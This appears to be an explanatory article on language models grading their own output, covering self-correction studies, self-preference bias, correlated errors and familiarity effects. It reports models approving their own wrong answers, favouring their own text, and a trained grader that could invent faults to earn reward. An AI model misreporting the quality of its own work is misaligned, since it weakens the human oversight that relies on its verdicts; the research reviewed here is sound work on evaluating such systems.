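# When a language model grades its own output: why it helps, why it is biased, and what temperature and separate instructions change

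## What does it mean for a model to grade its own output?

Self-grading means asking a language model to score, criticise or approve an answer that the same model wrote. Language models, the programs behind coding agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use self-grading mostly because it saves them from reading the answer themselves or paying for a second model. The model call that writes the answer is the generator, and the call that judges it is the grader. Both use the same model, but their instructions may be quite different.

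When a model grades its own output, "self" means only that the same underlying model writes the output and grades it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses the word in this purely empirical sense, which leaves open whether the model has any notion of itself.

### Tokens, turns and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A higher temperature setting makes each pick more random, and a lower one makes it more predictable. Anthropic warns that even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs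 may produce different outputs.

The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on while it writes, including its own unfinished reply. In a chat, that text is divided into labelled parts. The system instructions, or system prompt, set the model's role and rules for the whole conversation. A glossary from the University of Virginia describes them as hidden, since the person chatting usually does not see them. User turns contain messages from the person, or from a program in a person's place. Assistant turns contain the model's replies. Each time the conversation continues, the model receives the earlier turns again as part of its input.

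A model ordinarily has no record of having written an answer except the answer's presence in an assistant turn. If someone copies the answer into a new conversation as ordinary text, only its style might indicate that the model wrote it. A developer can also put words the model never wrote into an assistant turn, which researchers call prefilling, and the model then receives them as its own earlier reply.

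### The forms a grade can take

Suppose a messaging program has a function that should return the last `n` items of a list, and a user reports that it drops the newest item. A model writes a one-line fix in Python: `return items[-n:]`. The fix works when `n` is positive. When `n` is zero, it returns the entire list instead of an empty one, because minus zero is zero. Someone then asks the model whether its fix is correct.

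The grade may be a score. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches (sets of changes to a program) from 1 to 10. A 9 or 10 meant that the patch should pass all tests robustly, and a 5 or 6 meant that it dealt with the core issue but had flaws such as errors in edge cases. A fair grader would give `items[-n:]` about a 6. Panickssery and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 5 and averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so the score didn't depend on a single random sample. A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4.

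The grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) weighs this pairwise comparison against single scores. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judging model changes. Pairwise judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. A third variant gives the grader a reference solution to compare with. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. The answers came from other models, so this was not self-grading,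 but it suggests how much a grade can depend on what else is in the prompt.

Software pipelines often need a verdict of approve or reject. Accepting a wrong answer, such as `items[-n:]`, is a false approval, and rejecting a sound fix is a false rejection. Developers commonly turn scores into a verdict by setting a threshold. An engineering account from Anthropic describes a grader that scored each stage of an app's construction on several criteria, and a stage failed if any score fell below its minimum. False rejections are less well known, but Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, warn that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even when the work is sound.

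The remaining form is a critique followed by a revision, and two early papers set the pattern for it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a harmful request, let it answer, asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and then asked it to rewrite the answer accordingly. They could repeat the critique and revision, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution". In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general loop. The model writes an answer, is given the task and the answer and asked for specific feedback, and is then given the whole history and asked for a better version. In one of their examples, the model adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* in a slow loop, criticises this as brute force, and replaces it with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The process ends after a set number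 of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback signals that the work is done, and in the second case a critique that finds nothing to fix works as an approval.

### One fix, three arrangements

None of these forms determines where the grading takes place. Khullar and colleagues published their prompts, and the code fix fits easily into them.

In the same-reply arrangement, a single message asks the model to write a patch and then rate the correctness of "your patch". The model does both in one call, so it writes the rating a few tokens after the code, with everything it wrote while working out the fix still in its context.

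In the later-turn arrangement, the fix appears in one assistant turn, the user asks for a rating of "the above patch", and the model gives the rating in its next turn. A programmer sets up the same arrangement by reading a chatbot's code and typing "are you sure this is right?"

The last arrangement, a fresh context, starts a new conversation. The user's message presents the fix as a proposed patch, without naming its author, and the grader sees none of the exchange that produced it. Developers often add system instructions written for the grader alone. For example, in the managed review service that Anthropic's *Code Review* documents, a project can keep a file of review-only rules, which the service inserts into the system prompt of every reviewing agent. The prompt may also hide where the code came from. The one in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* presents the code as "a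 proposed code change made by another engineer", which is untrue if the same model wrote it.

A new conversation with its own instructions changes both what the grader can see and what role it has. If the grader then gives `items[-n:]` a stricter grade, we can't determine from that alone which change was responsible. The baseline in Khullar and colleagues' experiment is cleaner because it moves the patch into a new conversation but keeps the same rating scale.

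### Where models grade themselves now

Coding agents are the most visible case. In *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), GitHub announced that its agent reviews the code it has written and tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request, the proposal to merge a change into a project. In GitHub's example, an agent noticed that it had joined pieces of text in an overly complicated way and simplified the code. The same step also runs a security scanner, looks up new dependencies in a database of known vulnerabilities and searches for leaked passwords. Those are outside checks, which don't rely on the model's own judgement, but the difference is easy to miss when one product reports all the results together.

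Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents and found 208,145 that the same product had also reviewed. There were 40 of these in the first quarter of 2025 and 57,080 in the third. Most agent-written pull requests showed no sign of any AI review, but when Copilot's did get one, it came mainly from Copilot. The study matched products rather than models, so its count may include code that a different model reviewed, since Copilot lets paying users choose which model writes the code. It may also miss cases where two rival products run on the same model.

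The weight a grade carries varies a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company runs its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request, and the share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Only a person can approve a pull request, though.

Self-grading also happens in benchmarks, sometimes by accident. Many tests of open-ended writing or conversation have no answer key, so a strong model scores the answers, and when that model is also being tested, it grades itself. Zheng and colleagues (2023) did much to make this normal with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They showed that GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also gave the possible bias its first well-known name, "self-enhancement bias", borrowed from social psychology, but they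 could not tell whether it existed. Some judges did favour their own answers, but the researchers had little data and saw no easy way to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced *Arena-Hard*, a benchmark with GPT-4-Turbo as the default judge, which ranked models from OpenAI, the judge's maker, slightly higher than people did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested newer models that judge images as well as text, again found a tendency to favour their own outputs.

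In training, the grade changes the model itself. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its revised answers, had a model choose the less harmful of two samples, and used thousands of such choices as a training signal in place of human labels for harm. *AudioRSI* (2026) goes further in making judge and author identical. Its model answers a question about a sound recording several times, and a copy of the same model compares the lines of reasoning in pairs. Each one earns the average result of its comparisons with the others:

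$$R(s_k) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(s_k, s_j)$$

Here *K* is the number of attempts and *r* is the critic's judgement of attempt *k* against attempt *j*. Training adds this score to a reward for the outcome, so the model is not trained only on its own judgement of its reasoning.

### Three things people call an echo chamber

A common complaint is that a model grading its own output is an echo chamber. A more exact term is self-agreement, which means that the grader approves an answer, whatever its quality, because it shares the generator's errors, tastes or earlier commitments. These are different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

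A generator and a grader have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same questions, so that the grader does not catch what the generator missed. For example, the generator may write `items[-n:]` without accounting for the case where `n` is zero. The grader then checks the line with `n` equal to one, then three, and perhaps a number larger than the length of the list, but not zero. It would have passed the same line no matter who wrote it.

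Self-Refine reports a similar problem in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only about 75% of its first answers were right. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to errors hidden in a single line and to reasoning that looks consistent on the surface. A false approval doesn't always mean that the grader lacks the knowledge. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when they asked it separately, but it misjudged the answers they showed it, apparently because those answers misled it.

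A grader shows self-preference when it rates its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. This can happen even when every answer is correct. Suppose the model has repaired its fix to read `return items[-n:] if n else []`, and a different model has written `return items[max(0, len(items) - n):]`. Both are correct for every `n` from zero up, so a grader that keeps giving its own model's version the higher mark shows self-preference. A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right when those answers are better, so the preference alone doesn't establish bias. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model can prefer text it generated without recognising it.

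Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Suppose a grader gives the line `items[-n:]` a 5 when it appears in a user's message in a new conversation, but an 8 when it appears in an assistant turn. The code is identical, so neither its style nor its quality can explain the gap. Telling the model outright that it wrote the code has little effect by itself. The code's position in the conversation matters much more, and it matters most when the model really did write the code.

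One false approval of `items[-n:]` in a chat window could involve all of these, and examining it more closely will not separate them. To tell which are involved, one can show the grader the same line attributed to someone else, compare it with another model's fix of equal quality, and move it to a different part of the conversation. Self-agreement can also lead to the approval of a good fix. The verdict is then correct, but the grader would have given the same one if the fix had been broken.

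## Why can a model find faults in an answer it has just written?

A model may approve `items[-n:]` in one check and point out in another that the line fails when `n` is zero. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't "simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt". Checking an answer is a different task from writing one, and is sometimes easier. A check also gives the model more computation and lets it read the complete answer. And because sampling is partly random, the first answer may be worse than what the model usually writes. How much any of this helps depends on the task, and a grader that finds real faults can still do more harm than good if it also reports faults in correct answers.

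### What a second look adds

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In a satisfiability problem (SAT), you choose true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding a combination that works can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Sudoku is similar. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model score them, and compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with that of the full set. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got 8.8% right, and filtering raised this to about 26%. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, so even an easy check requires some ability to reason.

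The evidence is less clear for facts. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, much as a person may recognise a name without being able to recall it. With enough exposure, they could usually do both. But when Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to trivia questions, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. One likely explanation is that Davidson and colleagues gave their models the right answer to recognise, whereas a model that hasn't properly learned a fact may not include the right answer among its own guesses. Recognition can also fail when a fact changes, since models that Davidson and colleagues retrained on a changed fact produced the new answer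 but still confirmed the old one as well.

The extra computation matters most when an answer takes several steps, because a model writes from left to right and so writes the beginning of an answer before it has worked out the end. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four friends who wouldn't come and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice. When asked to review its answer, it found the mistake and corrected the cost from $18 to $24. Reviewing also helps with a paragraph that has to include thirty given words, because it is easier to check for each word afterwards than to keep track of them all while writing.

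Part of this benefit comes from reasoning that the model could have done at the start. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 got 75.35% of common-sense questions right when it answered without explaining itself. After a review in which it gave its reasons before its verdict, it got 75.92%, the same score as when it was told to reason in its first answer. The difference is tiny, but it fits the idea that a review can supply reasoning the first answer left out. If so, current models that reason at length before they reply should gain less from a review.

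Random sampling is the easiest of these to demonstrate because it needs no critique. Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and took the most common one, a method called self-consistency. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. So on many problems where a single answer was wrong, the most common answer was right. Voting works when answers are short enough to compare and the mistakes vary, so it doesn't help if all nine answers contain the same mistake, such as `items[-n:]`.

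### What a revision gains and what it costs

A critique followed by a revision can go right or wrong in two places. The grader first accepts or rejects the answer, and the model then rewrites whatever the grader rejected. Suppose that a share *p* of *N* answers are right. The grader catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and the revision repairs a share *r* of those. It also falsely rejects a share *f* of the right ones, and the revision spoils a share *s* of those. The change in the number of right answers is

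$$\text{net gain} = N\,[(1-p)\,c\,r \;-\; p\,f\,s]$$

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If the grader catches 60% of the 30 wrong answers and revision fixes half of those, grading and revising gains 9 right answers. If the grader also rejects 20% of the 70 right answers and revision makes half of those wrong, 7 are lost, for a net gain of 2. If it rejects 30% of the right answers, 10.5 are lost, for a net loss of 1.5. In this example, gains and losses balance when the grader rejects about 26% of the right answers.

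The formula also shows why a grader that helps a weak generator can hurt a strong one. Keep the original grader, with its 20% false rejections, but let 90 of the 100 answers be right at the start. There are now only 10 wrong answers to repair, so the step gains 3 and loses 9. In general, the step helps only if

$$\frac{c\,r}{f\,s} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the right-hand side is 2.3 when 70% of answers are right, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) draws the consequence for the last case: if a revision spoils more than one right answer in 19, even repairing every wrong answer will not make up for it.

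False approvals don't appear in the formula as a loss, because an answer that was wrong before the review is still wrong after it. But they matter to anyone who relies on the verdict. In the first example, the grader approves 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones. An approved answer is therefore more likely to be right than an unchecked one (about 82% compared with 70%), but it is still wrong about 18% of the time.

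A measured gain may not come from better answers either. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), which uses nearly the same accounting for small and mid-sized open models, separates changes in content from changes in format. A benchmark program may mark a right answer wrong because of its format. If the revision fixes only the format, the score rises even though the model hasn't corrected any mistake in its reasoning.

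### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested their Self-Refine loop on seven tasks and found an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. When GPT-4 revised its replies in a dialogue, judges preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original. In maths, the grader approved nearly everything, and GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The maths gains exceeded 5% when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

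Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied later that year. They tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside feedback, and found that it made reasoning worse. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. They tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers, but accuracy also fell for other models. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options on that test often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems with its answer tends to push it towards one of them.

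Earlier work had reported gains from two methods, RCI and Reflexion, but Huang and colleagues found that both used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A right answer was therefore never revised, so *f* in the formula was zero and the score could not fall. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score on the same common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The questions have five options, so even random guessing would raise the score if the program stopped at the first right guess.

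Huang and colleagues also objected that, in Self-Refine's task of writing a paragraph with many required words, only the feedback prompt clearly said that all of the words had to appear. When they put this requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first answers covered 81.8% of the words, more than Self-Refine had reached after revision. Applying the Self-Refine loop to these answers lowered coverage to 75.1%. Huang and colleagues also asked for methods to be compared using the same amount of computation. Having copies of a model debate a problem beat a single answer, but with nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple vote scored 88.2%.

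Liu and colleagues disputed the conclusion in 2024. They blamed the losses on review prompts with leading wording and on sampling at a temperature above zero, although Huang and colleagues had seen losses at zero as well. With neutral wording and zero temperature, the best improvement Liu and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 on the common-sense test is from 75.9% to 76.5%. This suggests that a careful review need not lower accuracy, but it's weak evidence that it raises accuracy much.

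The same year, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and largely agreed with the sceptics. They found no earlier work that showed prompted self-correction succeeding on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, or after training on a large amount of data, often more than 100,000 examples. Models could usually repair an answer once they had good feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves, so in the formula the problem lay more with *c* and *f* than with *r*.

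### Self-checking by prompting alone

The clearest recent success is in planning, where early attempts had failed. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests Gemini 1.5 Pro on puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the model has to move blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. The model writes a plan, then for each action it looks up what the action requires, checks whether those conditions hold, and writes down the resulting state. If it finds a fault, it plans again with the failed plans and their critiques in its context. The loop stops when the model approves a plan or after ten rounds. A separate program measures the final accuracy but gives the model no feedback.

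On Blocksworld problems with 3 to 5 blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model critiqued each plan five times and took a majority vote. Feedback from a perfect checker would have given 91.5%. On a set of delivery problems, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%. The gain was smaller, from 22.3% to 37.8%, on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the objects and actions. A perfect checker did no better there, so accuracy was now limited by the model's ability to plan.

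In experiments by Bohnet and colleagues, the benefit of self-review depended heavily on what the review prompt told the model to do. On harder Blocksworld problems, having the model review and revise its own answers raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When the review prompt left out the puzzle's rules and the step-by-step procedure but still asked the model to verify each action, accuracy was 64.0%. Without that request, it was 57.5%, barely better than with no review. The review very rarely rejected a correct answer, and most of the remaining errors were wrong answers it approved. It is therefore useful in a revision loop, since it seldom spoils a right answer, but unreliable for final approval.

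The loop took about six model calls per problem, but the main comparison is with a single plan, so these results don't show how well it compares with other uses of the same computation. Some of the best scores also relied on example critiques whose verdicts an outside program had confirmed.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, and counted repaired and spoiled answers separately. For SAT problems, the model answered and then revised. For BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, it wrote a critique in between. Some of the results, as percentages of all questions:

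| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
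| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models tested, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced more than three quarters of its correct answers with wrong ones, but its score rose slightly because it had so many wrong answers to change. That looks more like guessing again than correcting errors, and the rise was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate each BBEH subtask, and revision helped more where answers were rated easier to verify or as needing more reasoning. They did not compare revision with voting, so Huang and colleagues' objection that the two should be compared at equal compute still applies.

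The Gemini Pro models may have gained little because stronger models make fewer errors, and the errors they do make may be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified 62% of GPT-3.5's maths errors as calculation mistakes, which careful rereading can catch, but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. More of the DeepSeek model's errors came from setting up the problem wrongly. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds of review, whereas the DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. These are older models, but Song and colleagues found something similar. A grader's verdicts became less useful when they kept the grader the same and made the generator stronger.

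Everyday work is harder to check than a logic formula. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 found about 28% of them in a single review in the original session, and a second review in that session did no better.

### Self-checking after training

Training can make a model much better at judging its own work, and the best evidence comes from mathematical proofs. A proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty argument, so checking the conclusion is not enough to judge the proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with a model that showed the usual weakness when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same reply. It tended to declare the proof correct even when a separately trained grader easily found flaws.

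They built that separate grader first. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and training rewarded the grader for coming close to their scores. This left a loophole, because the grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and added its judgement to the reward. They then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, with the reward

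$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

as long as the reply has the required format. The first term is the grader's score for the proof. The second is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the grader's and the faults it describes are real. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it accurately describes what is wrong, it earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. So honesty about a failure pays, but much less than success.

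The finished model could both write proofs and check them. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the most promising ones to address the faults it had found. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and where it failed, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof. Its approval was therefore informative in a way that an untrained model's was not. Some of that information came from mathematicians, whose scores had shaped the grader before the model judged its own work.

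Learning to check answers may also make a model better at producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models only to verify their own maths solutions. These models then solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, sometimes better, and with shorter reasoning. Knowing when to leave an answer alone seems to be part of the skill. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some methods that self-corrected very often were less accurate than one that did so more selectively.

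The system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It generated, checked and refined its proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker, other tools or internet access. This is self-grading only in a loose sense, because the system combined three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of them specially trained.

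## Why does the same model tend to agree with itself?

A model may overlook the same case, such as `n` being zero, both when it writes a fix and when it reviews it. Correlated errors like this can make an approval almost worthless, even though they involve no bias towards the author. Self-preference, where a grader favours its own model's text, needs a further explanation. Researchers have proposed that the text is familiar to the grader, that the grader recognises it as its own, or that the same preferences shaped both the answer and the grade.

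### What an approval is worth

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the grader approves 90% of the right ones, or 63. If it also approves 20% of the 30 wrong ones, 6 wrong answers get through, and an approved answer is right 91% of the time (63 out of 69). Now suppose the grader shares many of the generator's mistakes and approves 70% of the wrong answers. Then 21 get through, and an approved answer is right only 75% of the time (63 out of 84). The grader approves the same number of right answers in both cases, so testing it only on right answers would not reveal the difference.

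The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

If a grader approves a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*. When *a* is 90%, that factor is 4.5 if the grader approves 20% of wrong answers and about 1.3 if it approves 70%. If it approves 90% of them, the factor is 1 and approval carries no information. Approval is therefore evidence only to the extent that the grader's errors are independent of the generator's. Asking the same grader again removes some of its random errors, but not the mistakes it shares with the generator.

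Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared graders similarly. They subtracted the generator's accuracy from the accuracy of the approved answers and called the difference the verifier gain. In the two cases above, the gain is 21 points and 5 points. In tests of 37 open models on nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when models graded themselves and largest when the grader came from a different model family. Models that solved the problems better approved a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families.

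Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models tend to agree with themselves partly because they already check their work while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If a model has already checked its answer, it has missed any errors that remain, and there is little reason to expect it to catch them on a second check.

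Different models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs drawn from 71 models picked the same wrong option on 60% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the first model had chosen the same wrong option. A model that marked its own work this way would get nearly full marks, whatever its real accuracy.

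The correlation also limits what a panel of graders can add. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes it worth about 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which had models label products for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges are then worth about 1.3 votes in the one case and 1.5 in the other. A different family helps, but it is a long way from a second independent opinion.

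A strong model's mistakes may be hard for any grader to spot, so a high rate of false approvals on its own answers doesn't prove that it makes the same errors when grading as when answering. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own maths solutions. But all three graders the paper compared, including GPT-5, were also worse at spotting errors in the stronger models' solutions than in Claude Sonnet 4's.

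In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to find out. On tests that both GPT-5's code and another strong model's code had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code between five and twelve times as often as the other model's, depending on the other model. Two programs can fail a test for different reasons, so this could happen if GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code and misread it the same way when it graded it.

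### Familiarity

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text, whoever wrote it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the text is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

*T* is the number of tokens, and each *P* is the probability the model gives to a token, given everything before it. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. A model tends to give its own answers low perplexity because it generated them from tokens to which it gave high probability.

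Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that graders favour predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

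They then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Four of the six models they could test this way favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. For most of them, the preference was about as strong whether or not one of the replies was their own. If that is right, a grader favours its own text mainly because that text is predictable, and it would favour text from another source just as much if it were equally predictable.

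However, the evidence had a large gap because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The model with the strongest bias was therefore missing from the test of its cause. They later found the same preference for predictable text in several Llama models, but couldn't measure those models' self-preference because they had no human ratings of the models' own replies. All six open models' replies were, on average, more predictable to the models that wrote them, yet three of the models rated their own replies too low. One of these three, oasst-pythia-12b, still preferred predictable text, so something else must have outweighed familiarity.

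Newer work supports familiarity as a partial explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from those families, excluding each judge's own. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than from the others. The judges gave tokens in same-family answers a typical probability of about one half, compared with about one quarter for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They don't treat the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, since predictable answers may also differ from others in other ways. Still, the remaining effect is hard to reconcile with the claim that perplexity is the full explanation.

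### Self-recognition

A model might instead favour its own text because it recognizes it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of news articles from two collections. One summary in each pair was by the model and the other was by another model or a person. They asked in one prompt which summary the model had written, and in a separate prompt which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, and all three models did better than chance. But when GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost never identified it as its own, even when it was.

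To find out whether recognition influences preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own text. The training data were pairs of summaries of up to 500 articles, with the correct author as the target. After the full training, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The researchers then measured preference on articles that weren't in the training set. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly in a straight line with recognition, including when the models were trained on one news collection and tested on the other.

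Better writing doesn't seem to explain the trend, since graders showed no general preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries over those of the original models. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or readability of summaries, and these models followed the same trend. The researchers took this as a sign that the fine-tuning procedure had not created the link, but it could also mean that the link isn't specific to recognition. Fine-tuning made the models more confident in their choices between summaries, which might affect their answers to both questions.

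The two models were also inconsistent judges before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs when the summaries changed places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to deal with this. They also say that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether models prefer their own answers. When a grader's own answer was worse than its competitor, the study replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that competitor, and checked whether the grader was less likely to choose the replacement. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries an average probability of 47%, but gave other models' losing summaries about 70%. GPT-3.5 also gave other models' losing summaries a higher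 probability than its own, on both collections. It seems that GPT-4 often chose its own weaker summary because it was poor at telling which summary was better, not because it had written it.

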